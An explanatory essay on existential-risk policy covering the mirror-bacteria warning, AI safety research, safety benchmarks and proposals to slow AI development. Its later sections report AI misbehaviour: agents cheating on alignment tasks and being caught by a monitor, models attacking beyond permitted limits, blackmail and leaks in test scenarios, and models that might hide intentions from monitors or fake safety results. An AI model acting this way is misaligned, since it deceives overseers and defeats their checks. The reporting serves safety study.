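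Every molecule in a mirror bacterium would be the mirror image of its ordinary form. The molecules would still fit each other, so the bacterium should work as well as the ordinary one it copied. Evolution could not produce one, because evolution changes organisms in small steps and all the molecules would have to be reversed at once. Scientists might one day build one, and some began early work towards it.

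In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could escape much of what keeps ordinary bacteria in check (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules. Immune cells normally cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces, which helps the body make antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins have resisted this cutting and have not reliably triggered antibodies.

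Bacteria often slip through small breaks in the skin, gut or lungs, and the immune system usually clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. They would not need a special way to attack each species, so they might infect many kinds of animals and plants. In soil and water, the viruses that normally infect bacteria could not infect them, and many microscopic predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have less to eat, since many nutrients have the wrong handedness for them, but some common bacteria can live on nutrients with no handedness.

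Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out a mirror bacterium that spreads through many ecosystems and kills a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They also doubt that safeguards would be enough. Scientists could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient that exists only in the laboratory, but evolution or human error might defeat this, and once the bacteria existed, others could make a version without the safeguard. Medicines might protect some people but could not protect wild plants and animals across the planet. They therefore recommend that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

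### The response since 2024

Scientists had already warned in *Science* in 1992 that mirror organisms would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) recounts that funders still treated mirror cells as an interesting challenge. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a team that wanted to design and "safely deploy" them, and Chinese and European bodies supported related projects. In the same year Open Philanthropy, a foundation with a biosecurity programme, began funding the biologist Kevin Esvelt to investigate biological dangers, including mirror life, according to Ornes in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*.

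The group that eventually issued the warning was much broader than the one that began the work. Two of its members write in Think Global Health that it included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Some of the group had spent years working towards what they now warned against, and most had at first doubted the danger. A warning is better evidence when it comes from experts who gave up a goal of their own than from experts who already agreed, though people who talk to each other for months can also persuade each other of a mistake.

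At a biotechnology conference at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 experts signed a statement against creating mirror life, according to the news site ECOticias. Conferences in Paris and Manchester followed. Several American funders said they would not pay for work towards mirror organisms, while Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to a list of topics with potential for misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium.

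Official bodies largely endorsed the warning in 2026. In February, WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) described possible catastrophic harm to people, animals, plants and the environment, and few benefits beyond satisfying curiosity. According to United Nations University, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board in March called the risks of mirror life "extraordinarily high" and those of individual mirror molecules low. The American policy that ended funding for the most dangerous experiments on pathogens in July 2026 also covers creating mirror organisms. Scientists and officials met again in Singapore in late September.

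None of this amounts to a worldwide ban. According to CITI Program, which trains researchers in regulations and ethics, the American policy does not cover privately funded work, and stopping such work would require a new law. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not even agreed to a moratorium on research that would lead directly to mirror life.

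### Disagreement about the danger

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, is the best-known critic of the warning. According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), Perrin objected soon after it appeared that it gave too little coverage to immune defenses, the many traits that make a bacterium harmful, and the drugs available. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), Perrin adds that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. Several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness, and chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. Perrin expects mirror organisms to be far less of a threat than drug-resistant germs or diseases that jump from animals to people.

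Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that mirror bacteria would survive in the wild. He told Scientific American that they would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*).

Some of these points have answers. Simulations by Fady and a colleague suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, and WHO expects the same. Mirror antibiotics would help, but antibiotics usually work alongside the immune system and would be less effective without it. The evidence on the immune system is weaker. Ireland notes that glycans, the sugars the body uses to tell its own cells from others, vary in handedness between species, which might make mirror bacteria easier to recognise than the warning suggests. Perrin's animal studies and the experiments that Adamala and colleagues cite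 can both be right, since the immune system may respond sometimes but not reliably.

Researchers can test much of this safely by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, without making anything alive. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience offers grants for this work. Such experiments cannot show whether mirror bacteria would outcompete other bacteria in soil or the sea, because only releasing mirror bacteria would show that.

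The critics question how dangerous mirror bacteria would be. Their doubts would matter more if the bacteria offered large benefits, for which people accept some risk. Because they don't, even someone who thinks Perrin and Ellington are probably right has a reason not to build them.

### Useful molecules and where to stop

The benefits at stake come mainly from mirror molecules, which last longer in the body because enzymes cannot easily break them down. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid. One of these medicines, etelcalcetide, treats some dialysis patients and consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. Adamala and colleagues want no new limits on research into mirror molecules or on most work on artificial cells.

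*The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (Rigouts and Becker, 2026) describes hopes that mirror bacteria would yield more stable medicines, long-term data storage and new tools for bioengineering. The bacteria could in principle produce mirror molecules, but chemists can already make such molecules without them, and WHO thinks improved chemical methods could meet medical needs.

The disagreement is sharper over the steps in between, such as making a mirror ribosome. A ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, consists of more than 50 proteins and several strands of RNA. A mirror version would make mirror proteins much easier to produce, but it would also bring a mirror cell closer. Some scientists think nobody should ever make one. Fady would rather nobody did, but could accept it if it never went into a cell.

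Sebastian Oehm, a co-author of the warning whose company works on mirror proteins, wants the limit set well short of a living mirror bacterium, so that a small breach would not lead to disaster. Adamala and colleagues would draw the line at making a full mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell. They also suggest monitoring sales of the building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA. Suppliers that already check orders for dangerous sequences could help with this, so an agreement not to build mirror bacteria would be easier to enforce if all DNA suppliers screened their orders.

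### Publicity

A public warning about a biological danger also tells malicious people about it. Daniel raised this worry about making biosecurity more prestigious, and it applies more strongly to mirror bacteria, since almost nobody outside a few specialities had heard of them before December 2024. The warning came with a 299-page technical report on their feasibility and dangers. Ellington also doubted that it made sense to raise an alarm so long before any threat existed.

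*Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay that supports the warning, takes the opposite view that people can avoid the threat, but only if they share knowledge of it. Without the warning, well-meaning scientists with public grants would have been the most likely to build mirror bacteria, as the projects of 2019 show. Nobody could have warned them all privately, because nobody knew who would take up the work next, and funders cannot refuse a project because of a danger they have never heard of.

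Publicity therefore lowers the risk if it stops more well-meaning builders than it attracts malicious ones, as it probably will for the next decade or so. James Smith, who directs the fund that organises much of the discussion, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that people estimate making mirror life would cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Few terrorists could afford that, and a state that could afford it would have trouble protecting its own people and crops. The balance may shift as the cost falls, and the idea will still be public then.

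The case for secrecy about weak DNA suppliers is different because an attacker could use the information immediately. Scientists don't need to know which companies skip their checks in order to work safely, but those who might build a mirror cell do need to know why that would be dangerous. Regulators can inspect weak suppliers without publishing their names.

### Why so many people agreed

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American foreign policy institute, gives two reasons why an agreement on mirror bacteria should be easier than one on nuclear weapons. The first is that nobody has made a mirror bacterium, whereas nuclear weapons were already in use when experts raised the alarm. The second is that making one is a distant and expensive project that appears to offer little to anyone, while a government that gives up nuclear weapons loses a strategic advantage it has paid for and relies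 on.

It also helps that few groups are able to build mirror bacteria. If each group independently had a 1% chance of going ahead despite the warning, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 3% for three groups, 10% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The UN's scientific advisers expect progress in the field to reduce the cost and complexity. More groups could then try, and voluntary restraint would offer much less protection.

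Nobody knows how soon this might happen. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), from a Geneva foundation that studies emerging science, says most experts think mirror bacteria are one to three decades away. Earlier in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a cell from non-living parts that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. Building a mirror cell would take similar skills, though theirs was not a mirror cell and was not fully alive. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that a sufficiently powerful AI system could make mirror bacteria possible much sooner. The agreement is also easiest to keep while it requires no sacrifice, and the dispute over ribosomes suggests that it will become harder to keep as research gets closer to what it rules out.

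By Rose's standard, abstaining from mirror bacteria does better than most proposals. It could backfire through publicity, or by discouraging useful research if officials carelessly defined what was prohibited, but neither seems likely to outweigh the benefit if the danger is anywhere near as large as the warning suggests. Abstaining could also reduce total risk substantially, even on sceptical assumptions. Suppose that, without an agreement, there were a 10% chance that someone would build and release mirror bacteria this century, and only a 1% chance that the result would be an existential catastrophe. An agreement that halved the chance of release would lower existential risk by 0.05 percentage points, which is 500 times Ord's estimate of the risk from asteroids and comets. These inputs are invented, and no one has yet surveyed experts for better ones.

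## Research on making AI systems safe

Biologists would lose little by not building mirror bacteria, but companies are already building powerful AI systems and hope to earn a great deal from them. Many people who worry about AI therefore put their hopes in research to make these systems safe. Ord estimates the existential risk from AI this century at about 10%, more than half of his total of 1 in 6 for all causes.

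McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, counts AI safety research among "robustly positive" actions, meaning those very likely to help across a wide range of possible futures, because it lowers existential risk and is "unlikely to backfire". McAleese does not apply the label to either speeding up or slowing down AI. Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, puts faster safety research first on a list of priorities, but warns that every item on the list could easily make things worse.

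### What the research covers

Alignment research tries to train AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Interpretability research studies the computations inside a system, for instance to find out whether its answers are honest. Evaluations test whether a system can do dangerous things, such as helping someone make a weapon, and whether it tends to misbehave, for example by deceiving its users. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) also includes work on robustness, which helps systems withstand attacks and unfamiliar situations, and work on the organisations and institutions around AI systems.

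McAleese guesses that a superintelligent system built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers that chance by about 1 percentage point. Both figures are very uncertain. If they are roughly right and someone eventually builds such a system, a year of this research reduces existential risk far more than eliminating the entire risk from asteroids would.

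### Learning from human feedback

Safety research can also speed up the development of dangerous systems. A method that makes a system more obedient usually makes it more useful, and a more useful product attracts customers and investment. The main historical example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a system's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training pushes the system towards answers that the second model rates highly.

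Researchers concerned about safety, several of them at OpenAI, began developing reinforcement learning from human feedback around 2017. They wanted to train systems on goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT, which by one outside estimate had about 100 million monthly users two months after its release in November 2022.

Some critics in the AI safety community think this did more harm than good. They argue that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and earlier models that had attracted far less attention, and that ChatGPT's success started a race between Microsoft and Google. One critic estimated that the effect was around $10 billion of extra investment. A researcher who had led some of the early work at OpenAI replied that training on well-written examples works nearly as well, that a free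 and simple chat window drew most of the users, and that the public would soon have noticed how good the models were anyway. By the critic's own figures, $10 billion was only 2% to 5% of a year's investment in AI, but the critic thought it would speed up the most dangerous work several times as much as average AI spending.

The researcher guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. At McAleese's rate of 1 percentage point a year, losing that much research time adds 0.02 to 0.08 percentage points of risk. Whatever the right rate is, human feedback reduced risk overall if it moved safety research forward by more than the time lost.

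Its defenders think it did. Researchers cannot study how a basic method fails until somebody has built it. For example, a system that learns to please human judges might learn to mislead them, and researchers can now create that problem in the laboratory and look for solutions. Several more ambitious proposals for alignment also reuse parts of the method. Critics answer that the method also hides problems, because it removes only the bad behaviour that people notice.

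If companies would have developed the method anyway, as defenders also say, then the safety researchers did less good as well as less harm, and their effect was to make the method available sooner. A better defence of the field as a whole is that it is relatively small. Todd counts thousands of people working full-time on reducing the dangers of AI and more than 100,000 working to speed up its arrival. The average safety project can therefore add little to the pace of AI development, though one unusually successful project might add more than all the others together.

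### Measuring safety against capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a way to tell which safety research is likely to help. A researcher can raise a model's safety score by changing only the behaviour that the score measures, or by making the whole model more capable. The second has an unclear effect on risk, because a more capable system makes fewer mistakes but can do more damage if it has the wrong goals or the wrong user.

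Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to report two measurements for every new method: how much it improves safety, and how much it improves general abilities such as reasoning or recognising images. A method most clearly reduces risk if it improves safety without improving general abilities. Their example is anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike anything in its training data. More accurate image models tend to be better at this, but some methods improve it without improving accuracy. Hendrycks and Mazeika also suggest training models on lasting human values rather than on customers' preferences about everyday tasks, because customers prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences can also improve general abilities.

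Some researchers reply that they must advance AI's abilities in order to study future dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of other people are already advancing them, and that safety researchers can use the results.

The proposal would have missed much of the harm that critics blame on training models with human feedback. They complain mainly that the method made existing abilities easier to sell, and tests of reasoning don't measure the investment that followed. A method could therefore speed up development without improving general ability. Conversely, a method that makes a model slightly more capable may lower overall risk if companies would have gained the same ability within months anyway.

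### What safety benchmarks measure

Two years later, Hendrycks joined a larger team that examined the safety measurements themselves in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). The team gave 26 chat models a capability score based on twelve tests of knowledge, language, reasoning and mathematics, and checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. Capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation with capability may largely be measuring capability too.

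| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | An AI judge, standing in for people, likes its answers | 79% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists prompts that people wrote to get around its safeguards | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids doing harm in text adventure games | −50% |
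| Sycophancy | It does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. Sometimes the result depended on the formula used, as with measures of calibration. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, adds a model's calibration error to a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 20.1%. A company could therefore improve its Brier score by training a larger model and present the improvement as progress on safety.

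A high correlation suggests that scores on a benchmark will rise anyway as models become more capable, so safety researchers add less by working on it. It doesn't show that such work speeds up AI. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures anything important. The negative correlations are more informative. In these models, knowledge of ethics rose with capability, but sycophancy became worse, which suggests that companies will not solve every behavioural problem just by building more capable systems.

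Later studies partly support this. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined AI agents are to do dangerous things in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation. It found this inclination "largely decoupled" from general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the most inclined to misbehave, while Claude 4 Sonnet was also highly capable but much less inclined to misbehave. The study took its capability ratings from LMArena, where users vote for the answers they prefer, but Ren and colleagues had classed the same leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena, as a measure of alignment.

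Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models with more knowledge did better at ordinary customer service tasks (a correlation of +0.60, on a scale from −1 to +1) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second result is exploratory and comes from 21 models, and results from small samples can be unreliable. Among the study's first seven models, for example, those that did better on one safety benchmark tended to do worse on another (−0.64), but this correlation disappeared when the sample grew to 18 models (+0.02).

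Wang and colleagues also found that a useless judge could do well on a safety benchmark. R-Judge asks a model to say whether records of an AI agent's behaviour are safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A judge that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its alarms are correct. The benchmark combines these two rates into a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69

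Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A developer who chose a model by this score alone could pick a poor one.

### When a passed test makes people careless

Safety tests can also backfire when developers trust them too much and become careless. The weaker the test, the less carelessness it takes to cancel the benefit. If companies hold back any model that fails a test, and the test catches 80% of dangerous models, carelessness would have to make each remaining dangerous release five times as harmful to cancel the benefit. If the test catches only 10% of them, an 11% increase in harm would be enough.

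Nobody knows how often testing catches the worst failures, but recent experience is not reassuring. In September 2026 Anthropic reviewed cybersecurity incidents involving its models and admitted that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the permitted limits, which shows whether a model will attack something outside them. The new test should catch similar failures, but Anthropic says that finding the most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult.

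In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika thought false security from safety research was mostly a future problem, because many companies had no credible safety work that could reassure them. Several leading companies now publish safety results with their models, so this objection has become more serious.

A respected safety team may also reassure investors, recruits and regulators about a company whose other work is dangerous. Ren and colleagues describe companies presenting capability gains as safety gains to appear responsible, especially under public pressure, but do not measure how often this happens. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* calls helping AI companies the "trickiest and highest-downside" option on its list. Company leaders can always argue that they must move fast to stay relevant and do good later, and outsiders have no reliable way to tell whether they mean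 it.

The essay still favours such help in many cases, though its author discloses a conflict of interest, being married to Anthropic's president. A careful company can fund safety research and establish practices that its rivals copy. Most people who push AI forward give little thought to existential risk, so they would not stop if worried researchers stayed away. Whether the argument holds for a particular company depends on what it would do without its safety team. If it would build the same systems at the same speed, the team's departure would only remove the safety work. But if the team's reputation attracts money or helps the company avoid regulation, the team could do more harm than good.

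### Automated safety research in 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic released *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner in which AI agents did alignment research. The study covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and the disclosure of private information. For each one, five agents based on the model Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed ways to retrain a small language model, tested them and improved on the results for up to 48 hours.

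For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The score for each failure was the geometric mean of its benchmark results, which multiplies together the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark and takes a root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero, so the agents could not succeed by improving one easy benchmark. They were not allowed to train on benchmark questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

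The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model, and closed 65% of its gap. Anthropic's own training closed 72% in the released version.

On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the methods of six experienced researchers closed 20% on average. This comparison favors the agents, because they could learn from their results and submit their best of about 150 attempts, whereas each person proposed a method without seeing how it performed. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

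The study is still good evidence that developers can reduce common, measurable failures quickly and cheaply. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher. If AI progress accelerates, cheap automated research could help safety work keep up.

The study is much weaker evidence about existential risk. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that benchmarks can already measure, but a catastrophe could come from a failure too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Anthropic also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The study provides little evidence about the balance that Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted researchers to measure, because its rules excluded methods that clearly reduced a model's general abilities but not methods that increased them.

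The system that ran the agents could also speed up AI development. If someone replaced its safety benchmarks with programming tests, much the same process could search for ways to make models more capable. Anthropic has published the code, although other AI companies could probably build something similar without it.

A monitoring model found that the agents had tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most attempts because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in the reasoning it writes as it works, but warns that future models may not. If they don't, an automated researcher could produce a fraudulent safety result that nobody detects, and developers might rely on it when training a more powerful system.

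### Which research is most likely to backfire

Training that makes systems more helpful and obedient carries the greatest risk of speeding up development, because customers pay for the same improvements. Companies would therefore do much of it without encouragement from people worried about existential risk. Donors who want to reduce that risk have more reason to fund work on failures that customers rarely notice, such as deception that appears only in unusual situations.

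Tests for dangerous abilities are unlikely to speed up AI much. Making a model more knowledgeable about weapons, for example, does not improve its score on the weapons benchmark in the table. Like an asteroid survey, though, such a test lowers risk only if someone acts on a bad result, and a poor test can make a dangerous model look safe. Both problems are smaller when developers treat a failed test as a reason to stop and do not treat a passed one as proof of safety.

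Interpretability could help expose tests that give false reassurance. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* imagines researchers looking inside an apparently well-behaved system and finding that it checks each situation for a chance to misbehave in secret. One convincing discovery like this could persuade companies and governments to adopt stricter standards. But a better understanding of how models work can also help people build them. In Anthropic's study, the agents reduced sycophancy by adjusting a model's internal representations to produce better training examples. Developers might use similar techniques to improve abilities unrelated to safety.

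McAleese's claim therefore doesn't hold for all the work called safety research, though it is probably right about the field as a whole. It is most convincing for work that looks for hidden or rare failures, adds little to what a company can sell, and gives developers a reason to hold back a system they would otherwise release.

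## Slowing the development of advanced AI

Safety research lowers risk only if it is ready before the systems that need it, and AI companies are speeding up. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Slowing development would give safety researchers more time. Some people want individual companies to pause, some want the industry to slow down together as AI approaches a dangerous level, and some want governments to enforce a halt everywhere.

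### One company, an industry or the world

A company that pauses alone gains time to make its own models safer. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November until at least January. It moved dozens of engineers off work on its models' abilities and onto safety and security, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

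Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, hopes that competitors will copy its precautions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He admits that a company has the most influence of this kind when it leads the field, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the influence doesn't justify the acceleration, because Anthropic's own standards are still far too low (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). A company can pause without anyone checking, but outsiders then have only its word that the work has stopped.

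Coordinated slowing avoids the main problem with pausing alone, which is that competitors carry on. Todd would use it once AI can speed up its own improvement. Without a slowdown, Todd thinks the burst of progress that follows might take only 3 to 12 months. Even one extra year at that point could greatly reduce the risk, and it would be easier to agree on than an indefinite pause.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the first of the two essays, proposes a way to start. Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access, as some bank supervisors do, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian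 ones. Companies would keep training models throughout, but more slowly.

They would also have to agree on what level is dangerous. OpenAI suggests basing thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). But its chief scientist acknowledges that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, UA.News reports. Amodei wants regulators to block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching safeguards. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks it is more promising to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). It is easier for an inspector to count chips than to judge how dangerous a model is, and Lifland thinks disputes over such judgements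 are unavoidable with today's methods.

Lifland, who also wants to go much further than Amodei, proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. To enforce a worldwide halt, inspectors would have to know where every capable country's advanced chips are and how they are being used. Todd notes that nobody can yet track all the computers an escaped AI system might be using or switch them off quickly, although engineers could design chips that make this possible. Research into better methods would be harder to detect than a large training run, because it needs fewer chips.

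### When delay lowers total risk

Slowing the development of advanced AI gives people longer to make it safe, but leaves them exposed to other dangers in the meantime. McAleese, following Bostrom, distinguishes state risks, which accumulate for as long as people are exposed to them, from step risks, which come once, when a particular technology arrives. Asteroids and nuclear war are state risks. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field, is a step risk. If its arrival goes well, McAleese expects it to be able to protect humanity from the remaining dangers.

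Let a be the risk of an existential catastrophe when AI arrives without any delay, and b the background risk each year from other causes. If a delay of d years changes the arrival risk to a′, it lowers total risk when

(1 − b)^d × (1 − a′) > 1 − a

The left side is the chance of surviving both the delay and the arrival. If a is 10%, b is 0.1% and the delay is one year, a′ only has to fall below about 9.91%. Ord's estimates imply a background risk close to this value of b. He puts the total risk for the century at 1 in 6 and the risk from AI at 10%, which leaves about 7.4% for all other causes, or 0.08% a year if it is spread evenly.

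| Delay | Arrival risk after the delay | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 1 year | 9% | 9.09% |
| 1 year | 10% | 10.09% |
| 1 year | 11% | 11.09% |
| 10 years | 5% | 5.95% |
| 10 years | 10% | 10.90% |

A one-year delay that leaves the arrival risk unchanged adds only 0.09 percentage points to the total risk. If the delay also raises the arrival risk by one point, the total rises by about twelve times as much. For short delays, then, the background risk hardly matters, and the main question is whether the delay raises or lowers the arrival risk. Over very long delays, the background risk becomes important. A 50-year delay would reduce the total risk only if it brought the arrival risk below 5.4%. After about 105 years, the added background risk would outweigh the benefit even if AI were perfectly safe.

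McAleese makes a similar comparison by subtraction. If a year of alignment research cuts the risk from superintelligence's arrival by about 1 percentage point, a year's delay is worthwhile unless other causes add more than about 1% of risk during that year. Natural dangers add only 0.0001% a year. With McAleese's starting risk of 50%, the formula favors delay even at a background risk of nearly 2% a year, because about half of the futures lost to a catastrophe during the wait would have ended badly anyway.

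Background risk counts against delay only if AI would reduce it. If superintelligence did not reduce the risk of nuclear war or pandemics, people would face those dangers with or without a delay, and any fall in a′ would lower total risk. But another dangerous technology might arrive during the delay, before the AI that could have defended against it. If that added a 1% chance of catastrophe to the year, a′ would have to fall below 9.0% for the delay to lower total risk.

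A delay could leave a′ unchanged if nobody had a good use for the time. Amodei thinks this would have been true in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so researchers could learn little from them about those dangers. Amodei thinks today's models are very informative and that another year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. McAleese also expects alignment research to become more useful as superintelligence approaches, because researchers will be surer that they are working on the right kind of system. A year gained near the threshold should therefore lower a′ more than a year gained long before it.

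### How much delay a pause buys

In the formula, d is the delay in AI's arrival, which can be far shorter than the pause that causes it. In the AI Futures Project's model, putting off one pretraining run for six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous abilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic continued smaller experiments during its pause and said these would make up for some of the lost time.

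Amodei nevertheless calls six weeks "substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, since a six-week delay may erase much of a company's lead without greatly changing when dangerous AI arrives.

Amodei's proposed law would slow AI development by barring companies from using a significantly more capable model to help improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimates that if this applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it kept to the rule throughout.

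At McAleese's rate of 1 percentage point a year, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would lower risk by 0.3 to 0.4 points, and a delay of 2 to 3 days would lower it by less than 0.01 points. The calculation leaves out the engineers Anthropic moved to safety work, who could lower a′ without changing the date.

### Clancy's calculation for faster science

The same question arises for science in general. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Clancy asks whether a donor who made scientific institutions more effective would do good or harm. Faster science brings higher incomes and better health sooner, but it also lets many people engineer deadly viruses sooner. In Clancy's model, the annual risk rises once they can, and the world enters a "time of perils".

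If the new dangers could not end civilisation, faster science would be worthwhile as long as they caused fewer than about 12 million extra deaths a year, or about 0.15% of the world's present population. Clancy used forecasts from a 2022 tournament, in which both superforecasters and specialists expected far fewer deaths. Clancy's preferred estimate is that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to somebody who earns $50,000 a year.

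The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less certain. Clancy calculates that the specialists' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times higher than the superforecasters' do. In one version of the model, using the specialists' forecasts, the added risk from speeding up science outweighs the benefits if humanity's future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. The added risk is so small under the superforecasters' forecasts that the future would have to be worth vastly more for it to outweigh the benefits.

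Clancy's calculation is about biology and measures welfare as well as survival, so its break-even point does not apply directly to AI. It does show why the order of events matters. Clancy imagines a donor whose grants give terrorists new weapons a few years before AI makes a defence possible, and people die who would have lived if biology had advanced more slowly. Delaying AI while biology advanced at its usual pace could also create a period when such weapons exist without a defence.

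Slowing down is also not always safer when the danger lasts for a period instead of coming once. Clancy discusses a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which societies spend more on safety as they grow richer. In the model, faster growth makes each year more dangerous but can lower the total risk by ending the dangerous period sooner.

### If less careful developers take the lead

Critics of slowing down worry most that careful companies will slow down and others will overtake them. Suppose the arrival of advanced AI carries a 10% existential risk, and a year's delay would cut this to 8% if careful developers keep their lead but raise it to 20% if they lose it. If the year of delay also adds 0.1 percentage points of background risk, delaying lowers total risk only if the chance of losing the lead is below about 16%.

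In the United States, a law that binds every company would deal with much of this, but China is a harder problem. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the American lead would probably survive a slowdown, because Chinese companies owe much of their progress to American ones. They train models on the outputs of American models, a method called distillation, and copy techniques that American companies have already paid to test. ChinaTalk estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese companies would also wait six months longer to learn from it.

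Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead more, though less than one might expect. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that this should put them about 13 months ahead. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so if every doubling counts equally, American companies would lose a little over three months by giving up half their computing power. Giving up three-quarters would lose them about six and a half months, which would erase the whole present lead.

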